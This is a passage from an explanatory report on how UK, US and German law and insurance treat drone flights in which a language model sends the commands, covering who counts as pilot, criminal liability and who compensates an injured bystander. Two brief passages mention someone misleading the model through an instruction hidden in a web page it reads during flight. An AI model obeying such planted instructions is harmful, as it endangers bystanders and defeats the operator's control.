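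More respondents supported than opposed a limit on the number of drones per pilot, but most of them didn't want the law to fix a number, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*. The Commission agreed that a fixed number could be arbitrary and inhibit innovation. It would leave the CAA to set a limit in each authorisation.

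That makes sense for language models because the amount of replanning matters as well as the number of aircraft, as in the Navy missile study. The consultation paper suggests staggering flights so that a pilot doesn't have to monitor several takeoffs or landings at once. A firm could similarly prevent two models from sending approval requests at the same moment.

### Flights that switch between piloted and autonomous

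UK drone law doesn't address flights that switch between piloted and autonomous phases. The Commission doesn't say whether the government should allow them, partly because the human factors are outside its expertise. If the government does allow them, the Commission recommends rules on when a switch may happen and who is legally responsible before, during and after it (recommendation 6).

Suppose the software locks the contractor out for ten minutes while the model surveys the roof, then returns control. A drone flying at 5 metres per second travels 50 metres in the ten seconds the contractor may need to work out where it is heading. According to the Bird & Bird lawyers, the consultation raised the possibility of an acclimatisation period after control switches, and asked whether a pilot's criminal responsibility should stay the same throughout such a flight. Without an acclimatisation period,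 the contractor might be responsible for what the drone does during those ten seconds.

A flight could also switch from piloted to autonomous by accident. If the model runs on the drone and keeps photographing the roof after the contractor's radio link fails, nobody can intervene, and the exception for emergency procedures such as an automatic return home doesn't apply. The consultation paper says the definition of "autonomous" appears to cover whole operations, not single phases, which suggests that this would be a piloted flight that had gone wrong. A firm can avoid the problem by setting the autopilot to bring the drone home whenever the pilot's link fails, regardless of the model's commands.

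### What the operator would owe when there is no pilot

At present, the operator of an autonomous flight in the specific category must allocate the remote pilot's tasks. The Commission thinks this makes little sense for tasks during the flight, since nobody can intervene to perform them. It recommends instead requiring the operator to use a drone system that can itself meet the in-flight requirements, such as avoiding crewed aircraft (recommendation 25). The operator would still have to arrange the pre-flight checks, which staff or software could do.

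The contractor's firm would be judged on whether the drone system could avoid a collision, rather than on whether the firm had given collision avoidance to a suitable person or program. A language model alone would be a poor choice, because the models supervised surveys poorly in the UC Irvine tests. But a drone system includes its associated equipment, so the firm could rely on separate detection equipment and a conventional program that ends the flight. The recommendation refers to avoiding "any risk" of collision, which no equipment can guarantee, so the CAA would have to decide how much evidence is enough.

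The Commission also recommends requiring flight data recorders on autonomous drone flights, to help accident investigators (recommendation 26). The requirement wouldn't cover a flight that the contractor watches while a model sends the commands, because that flight has a pilot. It would still be up to the firm to keep good records.

Autonomous flights would stay out of the open category. The Commission argues that they need no exemption from authorisation because the UK version of SORA, which the CAA introduced in April 2025, made risk assessments easier. It doesn't expect approvals of the most advanced AI for at least a decade. But language models already command drones while people watch, so the definition of a remote pilot matters sooner than the rules for pilotless flight.

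### Criminal liability

Article 265 of the Air Navigation Order 2016, the main UK order on aviation safety, makes it a crime to break many safety rules. The Commission calls the article unnecessarily complicated and unclear, particularly about defences, and says it can produce results that are hard to justify. It recommends reform (recommendation 31), although prosecutions are rare.

Unclear defences are a particular problem for a contractor who wants to argue that the model made the mistake. The Order also makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to recklessly or negligently cause or permit an aircraft to endanger people or property. A contractor who sees the model send the drone the wrong way and lets it continue could be "permitting" the danger.

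The Commission also recommends that "pilot" and "pilot-in-command" include the remote pilot wherever the Order applies to drones. This would matter because, as the Bird & Bird lawyers point out, the law deems the pilot in command to have committed certain offences. They also report that the Commission provisionally thinks criminal sanctions should be the same however many aircraft a pilot is flying, because the regulator decides how many one person can safely manage. A pilot whose employer assigns them 20 drones would then face the same sanctions as someone flying one.

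### The four arrangements in the UK

The Commission's test makes the contractor the remote pilot in most versions of the warehouse job, including some in which they could do little to prevent an accident.

| Arrangement | Is the contractor the remote pilot? | Could they prevent an accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Yes | Usually, because they have checked the route and can stop the drone |
| Approval | Yes | Usually, if the screen shows where each command leads |
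| Watched | Yes | Only if the stop control bypasses the model and there is enough room to stop |
| Unwatched, with a working stop control | Probably, but they are not doing the job | Only by luck |
| Unwatched, with no way to intervene | No, the flight is autonomous | No |

When the contractor is indoors with a stop control in their pocket, they meet one part of the definition but not another. They can intervene, but they aren't monitoring the drone's course, even by a standard that doesn't require continual attention. It makes most sense to treat them as a pilot who is failing in their duties, because otherwise a pilot could escape responsibility by walking away. Canada's drone regulations avoid some of this difficulty because their test is whether the system's design allows a pilot to intervene, not what the pilot is doing.

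### Able to intervene, but not in time

A contractor can also do everything right and still be unable to prevent an injury. Suppose they are watching closely when the model turns the drone towards a person 15 metres away, flying at 5 metres per second. If the contractor takes two seconds to press stop, the drone will be only 5 metres from the person. If it needs 10 metres to brake, it will hit them even though the contractor intervened.

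The definition requires the pilot to be able to change the drone's course "at any time", but it doesn't set a minimum warning time or specify what information the pilot must have. These omissions matter more for a fleet supervisor who depends on software for alerts. If the software misses a fault, the supervisor can still override the drone but won't know to do so. The Orlando pilot, who saw green lights before launch, was in a similar position.

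The Commission argues for ignoring these differences because everyone needs to know who is responsible. If practical ability to intervene decided who the pilot was, the answer could change whenever the drone sped up, a bystander moved or the contractor looked down at a phone. Often only an investigator could work out who the pilot was, after the accident. A careless pilot might even benefit from having paid too little attention to intervene. The UK's approach to automated cars also distinguishes between vehicles that are self-driving and those that aren't.

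One objection to the Commission's approach is that a pilot has legal duties and can be punished, so a person with a nominal override could become one of Elish's moral crumple zones. The recommendations might also give firms a reason to keep such a person. A firm that flies with no pilot would have to fit a recorder and use a drone that can avoid collisions by itself. If the firm gives an employee a stop button and 20 screens, the flight would count as remotely piloted and neither requirement would apply. The CAA could refuse to authorise such a flight or attach similar conditions, but the law itself would be less demanding.

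The law could keep the Commission's definition and still deal with this objection. Calling someone the pilot need not settle whether they are to blame or whether the operator should have allowed the flight. Parliament could require operators to show before takeoff that the pilot will have enough time and information to intervene. At the warehouse, the firm would have to keep people outside the drone's stopping distance or slow the drone down. For a fleet, the operator would need an alert that still works when the software flying the drones makes a mistake.

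## Insurance and compensation after an accident

To be compensated, a person hit by a drone needs someone who is legally liable for the injury and has the money or insurance to pay for it. Fines and certificate suspensions do not compensate the injured person.

Suppose the contractor works for a small company that owns the drone, and is watching from the car park while the model sends the commands. After the last photograph, the model picks a position beyond the fence, and the drone flies at 5 metres per second towards a public footpath 15 metres away. Within two seconds the contractor presses a stop button that bypasses the model, but the drone can't brake in time and hits a woman in the face.

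Her treatment costs 200,000, she loses 80,000 in earnings, and a court values her pain and lasting injury at 120,000. The total is 400,000, in dollars if the warehouse is in California and in euros if it is in Germany, although real courts in the two places would value the injury differently.

### California: proving that somebody was careless

In California, the woman would sue the contractor and the company for negligence and would have to prove that they failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. Employers are generally liable for careless work by their employees, so proving the contractor's negligence is enough to recover compensation from the company. She could also argue that the company itself was careless, for instance if the same chat assistant had sent drones off course before.

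The contractor reacted quickly, so the claimant's lawyer would focus on how the contractor had prepared for the flight. The drone needed about 20 metres to stop, including the contractor's reaction time, yet the contractor let a model choose positions 15 metres from a public path without setting a boundary in the autopilot. The contractor could reply that the model made the mistake, but ArduPilot's manual warns of such mistakes, so a careful pilot would have prepared for one.

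An injured person would probably lose a claim against a contractor who had set a boundary, tested it and flown slowly if a hidden fault in the autopilot let the drone cross it anyway, because nobody at the company would have been careless. She would have to rely on her own health insurance and a claim against whoever made the faulty software.

If she wins, the contractor and the company both owe her money. Usually the company ends up paying, because California's Labor Code generally requires employers to reimburse employees for losses they incur in doing their jobs. But a small drone company may own little besides its drones, and neither Part 107 nor any other federal law requires it to buy insurance for this flight. Some states do require drone-specific insurance, according to the law firm Covington (2021).

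### Why an ordinary business policy doesn't help

Many US businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when the business injures an outsider. These policies normally exclude aircraft. The best-known decision on whether this exclusion covers drones is *Philadelphia Indemnity Insurance Company v. Hollycal Production, Inc., et al* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California.

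Hollycal was photographing a wedding in 2016 when its drone, hovering at about eye level, struck a guest in the eye. She said she lost the sight in that eye, and she sued for negligence. Her lawyer argued that a camera drone was equipment and not an aircraft, because it can't carry people or cargo. The court disagreed. It used the dictionary meaning of "aircraft", a vehicle for travelling through the air, and found that an aircraft needs neither passengers nor a pilot on board.

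The insurer therefore didn't have to pay the guest or defend Hollycal against her lawsuit. It could also reclaim the approximately $17,000 it had already spent on Hollycal's defence.

The decision is a limited precedent. Covington points out that the policy didn't define "aircraft" and that Hollycal didn't oppose the insurer's motion, so the judge heard only one side. Butler's *Drone Accident Excluded Under CGL Policy’s Aircraft Exclusion* (2018), a law firm's account, describes it as the first ruling on the question that the firm knew of. The reasoning is still hard to dispute, since the NTSB had already read the aviation definition of "aircraft" in much the same way in Pirker's case. Insurers can also add a separate exclusion written for drones.

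Hollycal's policy excluded injuries from the use of any aircraft that an insured owned or operated. Here the company owns the drone, so it couldn't avoid the exclusion by arguing that the model was flying. The exclusion also applied to claims of poor supervision, hiring or training, so the woman couldn't avoid it by blaming the company's managers instead of its pilot.

If the woman also sues the warehouse owner for hiring a careless drone company, the owner's general policy might cover the claim, depending on its wording, because someone else owns and operates the drone. Hollycal's policy had a second exclusion for flying craft of any kind, regardless of who owned or operated them.

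### Who must be in control under a drone policy

The company needs aviation insurance written for drones. A sample US policy for 2025, bound together with Global Aerospace's *Claims Service* (2017), covers up to $1 million per accident for an annual premium of $811. It would cover the woman's whole loss if the company met the policy's conditions.

Under its main condition, the policy covers a flight only if the company has approved the pilot in command and that pilot is "appropriately licensed for the flight being conducted". The policy defines the pilot in command as "the pilot responsible for the operation and safety of the aircraft". This definition suits the contractor because it depends on who is responsible for the flight, not on who chose each command. A certificated contractor whom the company has approved therefore remains the pilot in command while a model sends the commands.

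Other wordings are riskier, such as that of a 2019 sample UK policy from the insurer SkyWatch, which required that the drone be "operated only by persons recorded and described in the SkyWatch application". An insurer could argue that the model, not a recorded person, was operating the drone, and the company would reply that the contractor was operating it through the model. It is similarly unclear who is "manipulating the controls" under Part 107, but in the insurance dispute the uncertainty could cost the company $400,000.

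AIG's *Unmanned Aircraft Aviation Policy Declarations* (2022) sets out the state of West Virginia's drone policy with the insurer. It covers flights by any pilot the state approves, but only in daylight, within visual line of sight and generally no higher than 400 feet. If a contractor with such a policy had gone indoors to talk to the client, the insurer could refuse to pay. Global Aerospace would have a weaker case for refusing. It could argue that no one is "appropriately licensed" for an unwatched flight without a waiver, but the contractor does hold a certificate, and California courts resolve ambiguities against the insurer.

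AIG also excludes flights for "any unlawful purpose" that the insured knew about and agreed to. This exclusion probably wouldn't apply to the contractor, because breaking a flight rule while photographing a roof doesn't obviously make the flight's purpose unlawful.

Another clause in the West Virginia policy, for named operators only, limits cover to flights that stay at least 100 feet from people who aren't involved. Read literally, it removes cover whenever the drone hits a bystander. A court might instead treat it as a rule about how the pilot planned the flight. A contractor who had drafted and checked a route could then show that the plan kept the required distance, but one who left the route to the model would have no plan to show.

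The company's insurance may not cover a freelance pilot. Global Aerospace's standard wording covers the company and its employees, which doesn't obviously include a freelancer hired for the day. AIG covers people who use the drone with permission, but not those who charge a fee for services connected with it. The company's insurer could pay the woman and then try to recover the money from the freelancer. A freelancer should have their own policy, or written confirmation that the company's policy covers them.

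The company would also have trouble claiming on its insurance if someone deliberately misled the model, for instance by hiding an instruction in a web page that it read during the flight. Global Aerospace's standard wording excludes malicious acts and the wrongful exercise of control over the aircraft by someone acting without the insured's consent. *Shaping Aviation Insurance for Emerging Aerospace Risks*, by the aviation underwriter and lawyer Kuesters (2026), lists extensions that companies can buy to restore some of this cover.

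### The generative-AI exclusions of 2026

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced three optional general liability exclusions that US insurers can use to refuse claims involving a language model. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces their wording.

| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
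| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for a company's products and finished work |

All three define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text and code. A language model that writes flight commands fits this definition, but a conventional autopilot doesn't, because it follows rules that engineers wrote.

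CG 40 47 changes little for the company's own general policy, because the aircraft exclusion already removes cover for its drone. It matters more to a company that has added drone cover to its general policy. The warehouse owner could also lose cover because of a chatbot they didn't know about, since the AI exclusion isn't limited to systems that the insured owns or uses.

CG 35 08 affects whether anyone else can pay. If a small software firm sold the program that connects the model to the drone, the woman might win a product liability claim against the firm but find that the firm's insurance excludes her injury.

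The exclusions apply to injuries "arising out of" generative AI, and courts haven't settled how broadly that phrase applies. In the draft arrangement, which fits aviation law best, the contractor checks the model's route before uploading it. An insurer could still argue that the injury arose out of AI because the model proposed the fatal waypoint. The company would answer that a person's decision to fly the route caused it.

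The number of insurers using the exclusions is also unclear. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin describes a growing number of filings with state regulators and expects rapid adoption, though she thinks some insurers may charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at ISO's parent company, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher, in *What construction companies should know*, warns that CG 40 47 has begun to appear on policies and may leave a construction company in breach of its contracts. A drone company whose client requires particular insurance could have the same problem.

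Aviation insurers don't seem to have followed widely yet. Kuesters told a meeting of aviation lawyers in May 2026 that few AI-specific clauses had appeared in the London insurance market and that many policies neither include nor exclude AI risks. Insurance Times (2026) reported a list of risks that underwriters at an aviation insurance conference in April said they were watching, which included repair costs, cyber security and the weather, but not AI.

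One underwriter complained that many aviation policy wordings "were written decades ago". Global Aerospace's sample policy still excludes losses caused by computers that mishandle the change from 1999 to 2000.

Insurers could soon start excluding AI from drone policies. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association's wordings forum in April 2026, covered an absolute exclusion for AI and questions to ask insurance applicants. The US insurer Berkley already offers such an exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional advisers. According to Jones Day (2026), it applies to systems whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". An aviation policy with that definition might exclude a drone's ordinary obstacle avoidance as well as a language model.

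For now, a policy that doesn't mention AI is probably good for the contractor, because it covers accidents from the use of the drone whether a person or a model chose the command. But the contractor should tell its insurer in writing that a language model sends the flight commands, and ask the insurer to confirm that the policy covers this. AIG can void its policy if the customer concealed an important fact, and the model's role is probably one.

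### Germany: the company pays without fault

In Germany, the woman doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Section 33 of the Air Traffic Act (*Luftverkehrsgesetz*) makes the keeper of an aircraft pay when an accident during its operation injures somebody. The keeper is whoever uses the aircraft on their own account and controls its use, which here means the company. Neither a hidden software fault nor an unexpected command from a model is a defence.

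The company could pay less if the woman was partly to blame, for example by ignoring a barrier. She must report the accident to the company within three months of learning that she was injured and who is liable.

Strict liability is capped at €600,000 per injured person, or €36,000 a year if paid as a pension. Her €400,000 claim is below the cap. If her loss were €900,000, she would have to prove fault to recover the other €300,000, so the model's behaviour and the contractor's preparations would matter again.

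The injured person can recover damages from the contractor personally only by proving fault. Even then, German employment law generally protects employees from bearing the cost of slight carelessness at work. An employee who was grossly careless, perhaps by leaving the drone unwatched over a busy footpath, may have to pay a substantial part of the damages.

The company must also have insurance, because Regulation (EC) 785/2004 requires aircraft operators in the EU to insure against injuries to third parties. For aircraft under 500 kg, the minimum is 750,000 special drawing rights, a unit based on several currencies and worth somewhat more than a euro. The regulation exempts model aircraft under 20 kg, but a drone on a paid survey job is very unlikely to count as one. EU countries can set their own rules for exempt aircraft, and Germany requires insurance for hobby drones too.

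For commercial flights, EU rules require the insurance to cover sabotage and unlawful seizure of the aircraft as well. If someone had misled the model with a hidden instruction, a policy that met those rules would be more likely to pay than one with Global Aerospace's standard wording.

Because the insurance is compulsory, German law generally requires the insurer to pay the woman even if the company broke a policy condition. The insurer has to pay only up to the legal minimum and can then reclaim the money from the company. It doesn't have to pay for risks it never agreed to cover. An exclusion for all flights commanded by AI might place them among those risks, but German law doesn't allow terms that defeat the purpose of compulsory insurance. It is unclear which rule would prevail.

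### Can anyone recover the money from the drone maker or the model's provider?

After paying the woman, the company's insurer can take over any right the company has to recover the money from somebody else. Under both US policies, the company must not harm those rights after the accident. Deleting the chat logs or promising a supplier not to sue could harm them.

A claim against the drone's manufacturer looks weak. The drone received a valid command, flew to the position and braked normally when the contractor pressed stop. The claim would be stronger if the drone had ignored a boundary or a stop command.

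The model's provider is a more obvious party to sue, but the company accepted the provider's terms of service before the flight. Software terms commonly cap the supplier's liability at roughly what the customer has paid. If the cap were one year's fees on a $20-a-month subscription, the insurer could recover at most $240 of its $400,000. The terms may also restrict the use of the model in physical or safety-critical systems, and a company that ignored such a restriction would have a weak claim. Terms vary between providers and change often, so the company should save the version in force on the day of the flight.

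Some terms require the customer to indemnify the provider, which means covering its losses if somebody else sues it. The woman never accepted the terms, so she can sue the provider directly, and the provider might then demand the money from the drone company. Global Aerospace's standard wording generally excludes liability that a company takes on by contract, except in certain agreements with military or government authorities. AIG's exception is wider and includes some contracts about the use of a drone, though general terms for a chatbot might not qualify. A company that is well insured against the woman's claim could therefore have no cover for the provider's.

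The woman's own claim against the provider would depend on whether a model counts as a product. Manufacturers can be liable for defective products even when nobody was careless. Kuesters reports that some US courts have favoured applying product liability to software.

In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product, including software that runs on a remote server. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which probably protects a volunteer who wrote the program connecting the model to the drone. The exclusion doesn't protect a manufacturer that builds such software into a drone it sells.

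The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it doesn't yet apply to any product. EU countries have until the same date to put it into national law, and the woman would rely on the German legislation implementing it. A drone the company bought in 2025 stays under the old rules, which don't clearly treat software as a product. A model released in 2027 would presumably come under the new rules, so both sets of rules could apply to the same flight.

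Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a claimant would still have to show that the model was defective. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely. The provider would argue that a general chatbot isn't a flight controller and that sending a drone to the wrong place doesn't make it defective. That argument is weaker if the provider advertises the model for controlling machines.

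The directive doesn't let the company claim for its own damaged drone, because it excludes property used only for work. But an insurer that has compensated the woman may be able to take over her product liability claim. The insurer might then recover far more than the cap in the company's own contract with the provider, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

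Accident victims cannot recover compensation from the model, which has no legal personality and no money. In 2025 the Law Commission raised the idea of giving some AI systems legal personality, but insurance lawyers predict strong resistance to this in aviation, according to DAC Beachcroft's *Autonomous flight*. One objection is that people at fault could use an AI system as a "liability shield".

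### What the Law Commission recommends for Britain

If the accident happened in Britain, the woman could also claim without proving fault. The summary of *Aviation Autonomy* explains that this strict liability for damage on the ground falls on the aircraft's owner or on someone who leases it long term. If the company had rented the drone for the day, the rental firm might therefore have to pay her first, even though it had no say in how the contractor used the model.

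The Law Commission of England and Wales thinks strict liability will continue to work for drones. It is less confident about claims against manufacturers and designers, which rely on negligence and the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It wants a wider review of both because of AI, and it began a separate project on product liability in 2025.

The UK government has promised legislation that would let ministers set insurance requirements for new kinds of aircraft. In recommendation 29, the Commission asks the government, when it reviews those requirements, to consider flights with several drones per pilot, the risk of the operation, access to data, and war risk.

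Operational risk matters most for the warehouse flight. People who responded to the Commission thought that insurance requirements should depend on the overall risk, not on the drone's weight or whether the flight is commercial. A one-kilogram drone is more dangerous when a model picks its next position beside a footpath than when it follows a checked route. Access to data would help insurers price that difference. The Commission doesn't specify which data, but records of the model's commands and the pilot's interventions would be more useful than accident reports alone.

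### Who ends up paying

The woman's injury costs the same in each case below, but the person who pays for it changes with the insurance and the place.

| What happened | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor was careless, and the company had suitable drone insurance | The insurer pays | The insurer pays |
| Nobody was careless, and the company had suitable drone insurance | Neither the pilot nor the company has to pay | The insurer pays |
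| The contractor was careless, and the company had only a general policy with an aircraft exclusion | The company pays, or the contractor if it can't | The company pays, and has broken the insurance rules; a contractor at fault may also be liable |
| The contractor was indoors, and the policy covered only flights within sight | The company pays, or the contractor if it can't | The company is liable; whether the insurer must pay her first is uncertain |
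| A careless freelancer flew the drone, and the company's drone policy didn't cover them | The freelancer pays; the company's insurer also pays if the company is liable | The company's insurer pays and may pursue the freelancer |

The second case is the most troubling for the woman in California. Even if a careful company had a million dollars of insurance, the insurer would owe her nothing, because liability insurance pays only when the insured is liable. She bears the loss unless she can prove that a product was defective.

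Pilots who work as sole traders have the most to lose, because if the insurer refuses to pay, the injured person can claim against the pilot's savings and perhaps their home. Setting up a company would only partly protect them, since pilots remain personally liable for their own carelessness. A drone policy that clearly covers flights in which a language model sends the commands is better protection.
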